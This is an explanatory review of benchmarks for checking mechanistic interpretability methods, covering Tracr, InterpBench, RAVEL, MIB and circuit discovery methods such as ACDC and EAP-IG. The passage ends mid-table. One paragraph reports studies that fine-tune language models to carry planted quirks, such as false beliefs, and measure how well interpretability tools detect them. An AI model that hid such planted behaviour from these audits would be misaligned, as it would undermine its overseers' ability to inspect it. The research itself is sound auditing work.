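# Testing mechanistic interpretability methods against known answers: Tracr, InterpBench, RAVEL, MIB and SAEBench

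## Why explanations of neural networks are hard to check

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights that determine its behaviour, and nobody writes down the algorithm that those weights carry out. Researchers try to reconstruct it afterwards. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide such a reconstruction into what algorithm the network runs and where in the network each step takes place. Many methods now propose answers to both questions. Checking those answers is harder, because for an ordinary trained network nobody knows the correct explanation (the ground truth) independently of the method under test. Five projects published between 2023 and 2025 (Tracr, InterpBench, RAVEL, MIB and SAEBench) try to supply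 a standard of comparison.

### Transformers, circuits and features

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind GPT-2 and today's chatbots. A transformer divides a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it in two steps. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as

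$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$; the formula omits a normalisation step. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. Because layers only add, the final vector is the sum of the initial one and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs, so researchers can study each component's contribution. The numbers that a component produces while processing an input are its activations.

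We can draw the same computation as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLPs, with an edge from each component to every later one that receives its output. GPT-2 small, a standard test model, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in it, treating each head's three kinds of input separately. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that carries out a given task, and circuit discovery is an automatic search for one. ACDC, a widely used search method, goes through the edges one by one and deletes each one whose removal changes the model's output by less than a set threshold.

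Circuits describe which components matter, but researchers also want to know what the activations represent. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look instead for features, which are directions or sets of dimensions in activation space that each represent one concept. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. If so, the feature directions cannot all be at right angles, and a measurement along one direction is partly affected by features that lie along others.

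A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to pull such overlapping features apart. Its encoder maps an activation vector $h$ to a much longer vector $z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}h + b_{\mathrm{in}})$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and on any one input most latents should be zero. The decoder gives each latent a direction of its own and adds up the active ones to produce a reconstruction $\hat h$. Training minimises

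$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the penalty. The penalty sums the sizes of the latents. Counting the active ones (their average number per input is called L0) would be more direct, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that count gives gradient-based training no useful signal. Neither term depends on whether a latent matches a concept that the model uses, so a low loss does not certify the dictionary.

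### Ablation and the interchange intervention

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing it and observing the output. In an ablation, they replace its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour on a task that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. The choice of replacement can determine the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), replacing activations with zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing them with values from other inputs.

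Ablation shows that a component matters but not what it represents. To test what it represents, researchers use the interchange intervention, also called activation patching, which sets part of a model to the value it takes on a second input. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to small networks that receive a string of binary digits and output 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose someone proposes that a group of units stores the running parity. Take the base string 1 0 1 0 1 and a donor string that begins 1 0 0. After three digits, the base string has parity 0 and the donor has parity 1. The researcher copies the donor's values for those units into the base run after the third digit and lets the network process the remaining digits, 0 and 1. Without this change, the network would output 1 because the base string contains three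 ones. If the units do store the parity, the network continues from 1 instead of 0 and outputs 0.

One success proves little when there are only two possible outputs, so the researcher repeats the test over many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions on which the network's output matches the prediction of the proposed algorithm:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{network output after swap } i = \text{algorithm output after swap } i\big].$$

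An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1 means that the algorithm correctly predicted the outcome of every intervention. He and colleagues trained 30 networks on the parity task. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but this did not determine their internal arrangement. The smallest group of units that passed more than 90% of the interventions had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

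### The missing answer key

The most studied task in circuit research is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model receives a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers commonly count an answer as correct when the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Wang and colleagues traced a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small by hand, and one possible test of an automatic method is whether it recovers that circuit.

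The methods used to find such a circuit are themselves fallible. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that stay largely inactive until the main heads are ablated and then replace them, so performance may drop only slightly even when the ablated part mattered. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which the IOI circuit failed on harmless inputs, and other work in which many published circuits failed strict tests of whether they were both sufficient and necessary. A circuit found in one model also doesn't serve as an answer key for other models. In the IOI experiments of He and colleagues, GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer, while five models with the same architecture but different random seeds needed two each.

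An explanation can also predict a model's behaviour and still be wrong about the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues recall a dispute over interchange interventions that may activate dormant pathways, which the model doesn't normally use. An explanation based on these pathways could pass the test but misdescribe the computation. We may likewise learn little about a task from a faithful circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, in five models, circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs used largely the same components whatever the task.

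Because trained networks don't come with a known correct explanation, researchers test interpretability methods in three other ways. Tracr and InterpBench build a chosen algorithm into the model, so researchers know it in advance. RAVEL and MIB take an ordinary trained model and label the variables that an explanation should locate, such as the country a city belongs to. SAEBench evaluates sparse autoencoders with proxy metrics, which are measurable scores that should rise with the quality of an explanation.

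### Whether there is one correct explanation

An answer key with one answer per question assumes that each question has only one correct answer. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption on networks small enough to examine exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, a function of two binary inputs that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Simpler logic gates can be combined into XOR in more than one way. For example, "a or b, but not both" gives the same results as "a without b, or b without a". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and the researchers asked which combination of gates it used.

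The researchers first ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR without error. For each circuit, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations, and counted 535.8 readings on average. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for groups of neurons that carried its intermediate values. They tried two algorithms, and both reached an IIA of 1 in the same network. After removing redundant placements, they counted 159 perfect placements across the two algorithms. Every candidate had a perfect score on the criterion used to find it, but none of the criteria yielded a unique circuit, reading, algorithm or location.

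As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the researchers left out the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal placement of an algorithm. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates, so networks that must compute more may have fewer alternative explanations. Even the largest network in the study was a toy model that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

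How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model can accept any explanation that works, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to know what the network does needs a further criterion for choosing between explanations. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate, and one extra node seems a weak reason to reject an otherwise perfect explanation.

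The problem extends to pretrained language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for an IOI circuit and then searched again with a penalty on every edge already chosen. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96 of them. Each solved the task with 100% accuracy when all other edges were set to zero. The search optimised directly for accuracy and low overlap, so the result proves that such pairs exist but is weaker evidence of how often an ordinary search would find them. A benchmark that grades a method by its overlap with one reference circuit could therefore give a working circuit a score close to zero. Chen and colleagues make this objection to benchmarks based on Tracr, and they also criticise MIB for rewarding the smallest circuit that preserves performance.

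### Different circuits, same mechanism?

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that two circuits with different edges might still be partial descriptions of the same computation. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated tokens, and then A B C again, and should answer D. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with tokens from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, plus a mixed control. Three repetitions gave 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands shared between 37% and 76% of their combined edges, depending on the model. Adding the edges that differed to the core shared by all conditions raised accuracy on other bands by 81–97% as much as on the band they came from, whereas edges specific to rare or common tokens should have helped mainly on their own band.

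The researchers also ran interchange interventions on the full models, without relying on the discovered circuits. They replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value on an input from another band, and in every model above 70 million parameters the output followed that other input at least 94% of the time. The swaps worked best in late layers (layer 23 of 24 in one model), where the vector may already contain the answer, so they are stronger evidence that the bands share a format for the answer than that they share a route to it. A control experiment strengthens the transfer result. The researchers trained six small transformers to answer by two different routes and confirmed those routes by ablation. When they applied the transfer procedure to these models, edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other.

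Mahale reaches the opposite conclusion about GPT-2 small and IOI. The study varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including the discovery objective, the type of ablation, the metric and the permitted circuit size, using only options from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers, which are incompatible accounts of the same model. Pairs of circuits agreed on whether an example was answered correctly in 60% of cases, and Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

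Much of the conflict comes from what each study held fixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words in the input but kept the procedure constant, while Mahale changed the procedure. The circuits also differed in quality. In the copying study, every circuit from a model with more than 70 million parameters kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51%. Picking one of the two names at random would give 50%, and two circuits that close to chance will often disagree whatever the model does.

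The studies also rely on different measures of sameness. Mahale's conclusion rests on Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to be expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on 82% of examples and have a kappa of zero. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015 overall and below 0.05 at every circuit size, so the weak circuits cannot be the whole story. But Bayat Makou and colleagues report low values too. Above 70 million parameters their circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples, with a kappa near zero for pairs from the same band and of 0.15–0.27 for pairs from different bands. They take this as a sign that errors vary from one extraction to the next without following token frequency. By Mahale's standard,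 their circuits would hardly count as interchangeable either. The two studies agree more in their measurements than in their conclusions: circuits can match in average accuracy and still fail on different examples, and the word "interchangeable" covers the first property in one study and requires the second in the other.

Neither result necessarily holds for other tasks. The copying task has a single rule, which makes circuits more likely to transfer broadly. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found on different variants of one task often had low faithfulness on each other's examples, and a single faithful circuit could combine several distinct mechanisms. The number of alternative circuits may also vary between inputs. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected neuron groups in three families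 of pretrained models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high.

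## Tracr and InterpBench: models built to contain a known algorithm

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out, and records where each step takes place.

### RASP, a programming language for transformers

The programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021. Every operation in RASP has a rough counterpart in a transformer. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. For the input "hello", the built-in variable `tokens` is [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4].

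Elementwise operations change each value separately, as an MLP does. For example, `3*indices` gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12]. Moving information between positions takes two operations, select and aggregate, which together correspond to an attention head. Select compares two variables at every pair of positions and returns a table of ones and zeros. Each row corresponds to one position and marks the positions it reads from. Aggregate then averages a variable over the marked positions in each row. If a row marks the first two of the values 10, 20 and 30, the result for that row is 15.

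Lindner and colleagues' main example is a program called frac_prevs, which computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", the first line gives [1, 0, 0, 1]. The second line marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones:

$$\text{prevs} = \begin{bmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

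The third line averages is_x over each row, which gives [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2].

### From program to weights

Tracr turns such a program into a transformer in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph with one node for each operation. In frac_prevs, `tokens` leads to is_x, and is_x and `indices` lead to the output.
2. It works out which values each variable can take. The list is always finite because the vocabulary and the input length are limited. Here is_x can only be 0 or 1.
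3. It translates each node separately, using a library of hand-designed components. Elementwise operations become MLPs, many of which work as lookup tables. A select and its aggregate become an attention head, with attention scores so large that the head divides its attention almost equally among the marked positions and ignores the rest.
4. It assigns these components to layers so that each one comes after the components it depends on.
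5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves them throughout the network.
6. It writes the result out as ordinary weight matrices.

The compiled frac_prevs model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, which consists of each token's identity, its position and a constant. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. Tracr's transformers alternate attention and MLP layers and always begin with attention, but this program needs an MLP first, so the first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP writes is_x, the second attention layer writes frac_prevs, and the last MLP also does nothing. A circuit discovery method should find the two working components and the connections between them.

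### Why compiled models are too easy to read

Compiled models differ from trained ones in ways that could distort a test. Most of their weights and activations are zero. Each variable has its own dimensions in every layer, even layers that never use it, so nothing is in superposition. The models also lack layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most transformers. Each variable lines up with the coordinate axes, so a researcher can read is_x directly from one entry of the residual stream.

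Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, showed that Tracr's weights are structured enough for another neural network to often recover the original program from them. They compiled about 533,000 random RASP programs and trained the network on the results. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced the code exactly in 26% of cases, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the original. They caution that weights from ordinary training are dense and unstructured by comparison.

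Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They kept the compiled layers fixed and trained a single matrix that every layer uses to read from and write to a smaller stream. The training loss penalised errors in the final output and in each layer's output. The frac_prevs model worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8 dimensions, the matrix kept mostly separate directions for the variables that the program needs, discarded the tokens a, b and c, and let the position variables overlap. Position variables are never active together, so their overlap causes little interference. Earlier work on superposition had found the same pattern.

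The second test case was sort_unique, a program that sorts numbers without duplicates. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The original stores each token's target position as a category, with one dimension for each possible position, while the compressed model seems to store it as a single number. Even this limited training had changed the computation, so the RASP program no longer described it exactly.

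### Training a network to hold a chosen circuit

A more realistic model therefore needs a training procedure that enforces the algorithm. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train new transformers using compiled models as templates. They pair each working component of the compiled model with a component in the same layer of the new one. The new transformer has up to four attention heads per layer, usually more than the template, so some heads are unpaired and should not be part of the circuit.

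The procedure builds on interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. It performs the same interchange intervention on both models and penalises any difference between their outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the compiled model, $N$ is the new network, $V$ is a component of $H$, and $\Pi(V)$ is its counterpart in $N$. The subscript $V \leftarrow s$ means the model runs on input $b$ while $V$ takes the value it would have on input $s$.

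This loss never intervenes on components without a partner, so they can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute $3x+2$ using only one of its three nodes. After IIT, the network can produce the correct output for every input and pass every intervention on that node while the other two still influence the output. For instance, the chosen node might compute $3x+2$ while one of the others adds $x$ and the last subtracts it. Swapping the chosen node's value gives the expected result because the other two cancel out, but swapping either of those alone gives a wrong answer.

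Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) closes this gap with a second loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Here $U$ is a component with no counterpart in the known algorithm, and $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$. This loss penalizes the network whenever a swap in $U$ moves its output away from the correct answer. A third loss trains the network to answer correctly without any intervention.

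InterpBench contains 86 models trained in this way. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4 write the RASP programs for 26 of them and took the programs for another 59 from TracrBench, a collection that Thurnherr and Scheurer generated with language models in 2024. The last model carries out a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The main evaluation used 16 of the program-based models. Gupta and colleagues trained each of these until it passed 100% of the interchange interventions on paired components and until swaps in unpaired components never changed its output on the validation data. Many of the 69 models added later miss one of these targets by a fraction of a percent.

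### How realistic and how exact the models are

Gupta and colleagues tested how closely SIIT models resemble normally trained ones in two ways. They first compared the distribution of weights in one layer of a compiled, an SIIT and a normally trained frac_prevs model. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.16 between the SIIT and normal models and 6.87 between the compiled and normal models. They then ran ACDC on all three kinds of model, ablated the components it rejected and recorded how accuracy changed with ACDC's threshold. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the results for normally trained models was 0.80 for SIIT models and 0.57 for compiled ones. Both tests are fairly coarse; for example, two networks can have similar weight histograms but organise their computation quite differently.

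The evidence on whether the models contain exactly the intended circuits is mixed. Under interchange interventions on separate test data, components outside the circuit had almost no effect, whereas some had large effects in models trained with IIT alone. However, in a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to add the same constant on every input, and zeroing the component removes that constant.

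Constants can't explain another result in their appendix. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value, which preserves any constant, the 14 classification models kept between 63% and 100% accuracy. The frac_prevs model's accuracy fell to 0% when answers had to be within 0.05 of the original output. It reached 84% only with a tolerance of 0.25, which is generous for an answer between 0 and 1. By the usual definition of faithfulness, some of the intended circuits would therefore score poorly, even though the models were built to contain them. Gupta and colleagues reply that ablating many components at once pushes activations outside their normal range. The training procedure may also have contributed. For these 16 models, it swapped only one unpaired component at a time, so several small effects could add up, or one component could compensate for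 another. In training the later models, they swapped a random half of the unpaired components together to discourage such compensation.

### Which discovery methods find the circuits

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to compare five circuit discovery methods. ACDC is the edge-by-edge search described earlier. Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn a mask that keeps or removes each node, with a penalty that favours small circuits, and an edge version learns a mask for each edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids separate interventions and estimates the effect of swapping every edge at once from the gradient of the loss $L$:

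$$\Delta L \approx (m'_e - m_e)^\top \nabla_{m_e} L$$

where $m_e$ is the signal that edge $e$ carries on the original input and $m'_e$ the signal on a second input. This is a straight-line approximation, which can fail when the swap is large. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs.

The score was AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a true circuit edge above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. ACDC clearly beat node-level SP (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison on hand-traced circuits had found the two about equally good. ACDC also beat plain EAP and, by a small margin, edge-level SP. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not significant (p ≈ 0.10). Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but a non-significant difference across 16 models is weak evidence that they are equal.

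The training procedure may have influenced this ranking. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in the models, possibly because they had trained them to 100% on both intervention criteria. SP and EAP rely on gradients and ACDC doesn't, so ACDC may have had an advantage that it would lack in ordinary networks. Shrinking every gradient equally would not hurt EAP's score, because AUROC depends only on the order of the edges. EAP's score would suffer only if the gradients were misleading for some edges, for example because the output barely reacts to small changes but reacts strongly to a full swap. Averaging gradients over several points, as EAP-IG does, would help in that case, which fits its better result.

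*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) later reran the five methods on 15 InterpBench models and one new model built the same way, and its results support some caution about the order.

| Method | p-value against ACDC (Gupta and colleagues) | Effect size in favour of ACDC (0.5 = none) | Median AUROC (Tan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | – | – | 0.979 |
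| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 | 0.975 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 | 0.960 |
| SP, edges | 0.028 | 0.54 | 0.855 |
| SP, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.74 | 0.848 |

Plain EAP had the weakest result in 2024 but came close to the leaders here. The AUROC values in the table use every threshold. When Tan and colleagues instead compared circuits at ten fixed sizes, EAP-IG had the highest median and ACDC fell behind it. ACDC and EAP-IG do well in both studies, but the order of the other methods depends on the models and the scoring method.

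A method with a high AUROC can still rank many false edges near the top, because false edges far outnumber true ones. The median true circuit in this comparison contained only 5.7% of the edges. Tan and colleagues therefore also limited each method to a circuit no larger than the true one. Under this limit, ACDC found a median of 56% of the true edges, and 71% of the edges it selected were correct. EAP-IG reached 58% on both measures.

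### What small models can test

InterpBench models are tiny, and each carries out a single algorithm, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components. Gupta and colleagues defend the benchmark as a "worst-case analysis", arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in these models will not give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model. Lindner and colleagues similarly describe tests on compiled models as a minimum bar. On this view, passing these tests is little evidence that a method will work on larger models.

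A method that fails on a small model may still work on an ordinary network, because the small model may not be easier in every respect. The small gradients, for example, could cause such a failure. Lindner and colleagues raise the same possibility for compiled models, which may lack properties that a method legitimately relies on. A failure is most informative when researchers can show that the way they built the model didn't cause it.

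The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues needed many distinct circuits to train a graph neural network to predict circuits in unseen models. They excluded 48 InterpBench models because their circuits duplicated those of eight others, and one more because the released model was defective. Many of the programs apply a single function to each element, such as squaring it or taking its cosine, which probably accounts for much of the duplication.

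Adding new cases proved difficult. Tan and colleagues applied SIIT to 30 further TracrBench programs and checked whether each trained transformer reproduced its program's behaviour on new inputs. Twenty-one failed this check and one did not compile within the time limit, leaving eight. These programs are only a few lines long, so it looks hard to scale the approach to anything like the range of tasks a language model performs. MIB later included an InterpBench model but relies mainly on ordinary language models.

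### Language models with a planted rule

Fine-tuning can also plant a known rule in a full language model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no to descriptions with ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each copy followed a random decision tree that used one to four fields. Another language model received ten of a copy's answers, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and predicted the rest. When the copy gave no explanation or a misleading one, gradient-based tools raised prediction accuracy by 3–5 percentage points from about 75%. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into token predictions, did not reliably improve accuracy.

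Such results depend on how researchers train the behaviour into the model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give small language models quirks such as false beliefs about baking cakes. The success of interpretability tools varied widely with the training method, even among models that showed a quirk about equally often. Mixing the quirk into the model's original training data often made it harder to detect than the usual separate fine-tuning, so tests that use separate fine-tuning may overstate how well the tools work. A planted decision tree also determines only which inputs matter, not where in the network the computation happens, so it can't be used to check whether a tool has found the right circuit.

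## RAVEL and MIB: labelled variables in trained language models

RAVEL and MIB test interpretability methods on ordinary language models. For each labelled variable, researchers work out how the output should change if only that variable took a different value. A method then has to find the part of the model that produces those changes. MIB also scores circuits, mainly by their faithfulness.

### RAVEL: changing one attribute of a city

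*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can find one attribute of an entity inside a model and change it without changing the others. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Cities are the largest group, with 3,552 entities, 150 prompt templates and six attributes: country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

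Suppose a researcher has found a feature that seems to represent a city's continent. While the model reads "Paris is in the continent of", the researcher sets the feature to the value it takes on "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now answer "Asia" instead of "Europe". If the researcher makes the same swap while the model reads "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French", because language is a different attribute.

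RAVEL gives each of these requirements its own score. Let $\hat y(x_A, x')$ be the model's answer to a prompt about attribute $A$ of entity $E$ (Paris) after the feature takes its value from a prompt $x'$ about entity $E'$ (Tokyo). Then

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big[\hat y(x_A, x') = A_{E'}\big], \qquad \mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Pr\big[\hat y(x_B, x') = B_{E}\big],$$

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A) + \mathrm{Iso}(A)\big],$$

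where $n$ is the number of attributes and $A_E$ is the correct value of $A$ for $E$. In the example, "Asia" counts towards Cause and "French" towards Iso. An intervention that changed nothing would score at least 50%. Its Iso would be 100%, because Huang and colleagues keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, and its Cause could not be below zero.

One test setting uses entities that did not appear in training, and the other uses entities from training in new prompt templates. A method that only memorised its training examples should do badly in both.

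### Distributed alignment search

Swapping individual neurons tends to change several attributes at once. Distributed alignment search (DAS), an earlier method by Geiger and colleagues, looks for directions in activation space instead. It learns $k$ directions at right angles to each other, the columns of a matrix $U$, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + UU^\top(h' - h)$$

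Here $h$ is the activation on the first prompt and $h'$ the activation on the second. The swap doesn't change the part of $h$ at right angles to the chosen directions. Training keeps the language model's weights fixed and adjusts $U$ until the swap produces the answer that the labels predict, such as "Asia" when Paris is given Tokyo's continent.

Ordinary DAS trains only on prompts about the target attribute, so nothing discourages it from changing the language as well. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS, which adds a penalty for changing the other attributes:

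$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(B)$$

RAVEL compared these methods on Llama2-7B, intervening on the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. The table gives Disentangle scores in percent for the best layer. Masked neurons are individual neurons that a learned mask selects for swapping.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
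|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Masked neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE scored below the 50% that an intervention with no effect would get. But its comparison with DAS was not quite even, because Huang and colleagues trained DAS on the interventions themselves and chose the SAE's latents with a classifier that predicted the attribute. SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the lost information can change the model's answers. The gap between the two methods therefore can't be attributed entirely to the SAE's dictionary.

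No supervised method could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. Changing one attribute in either pair tended to change the other. Either the methods failed to find separate representations, or Llama2-7B doesn't have them. Huang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and treat such failures as information about how the model organises its knowledge. The agreement between five methods with different training objectives supports this explanation, as does multi-task DAS's success in separating language from continent. However, all five methods looked for neurons or linear directions at a single token position, so they would miss a representation that was non-linear or spread over several tokens.

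### MIB's circuit track

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), extended this kind of test to more tasks and added a separate track for circuits. The circuit track uses IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours stated in the prompt, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Researchers can develop methods on public data and submit the results to a leaderboard, which scores them on a private test set.

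MIB measures a circuit $C$ by how far the model prefers the correct answer to the one that would fit a second input. This preference, $m$, is a difference between logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model $N$ and with the empty circuit $\varnothing$, in which every component takes its value from the second input:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

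Suppose the correct answer leads by 4 in the full model and trails by 1 in the empty circuit. A circuit with a lead of 3 has a faithfulness of (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that reduce the correct answer's lead. A circuit with a lead of 9 would have a faithfulness of 2.

To avoid judging a method by one arbitrary circuit size, Mueller and colleagues compute two areas from the faithfulness of circuits $C_k$, where $k$ is the share of the model's edges that the circuit may contain:

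$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A method gets a higher, better circuit performance ratio (CPR) when it finds components that help with the task. The best circuit–model distance (CMD) is zero, which means the circuits behave like the full model. To score well on CMD, a method must also find the components that make the answers worse, so this metric suits a researcher who wants to explain the whole computation.

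Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and join the points with straight lines. If every circuit with up to half of the edges reproduced none of the behaviour, CMD would be 0.75, which is about what random circuits score. Small circuits have little influence on CMD, so a method that needs 5% of the edges to match the model, instead of 1%, scores only about 0.03 worse. MIB's preference for small circuits, which Chen and colleagues criticise, is therefore weak in the range where many true circuits probably lie.

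### Faithfulness against a known circuit

Mueller and colleagues also trained one small transformer to contain a simplified IOI circuit, following the InterpBench procedure. They could calculate AUROC for this model because they knew which edges belonged to the circuit.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 on IOI | CMD, Qwen-2.5 on IOI | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
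| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP with average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

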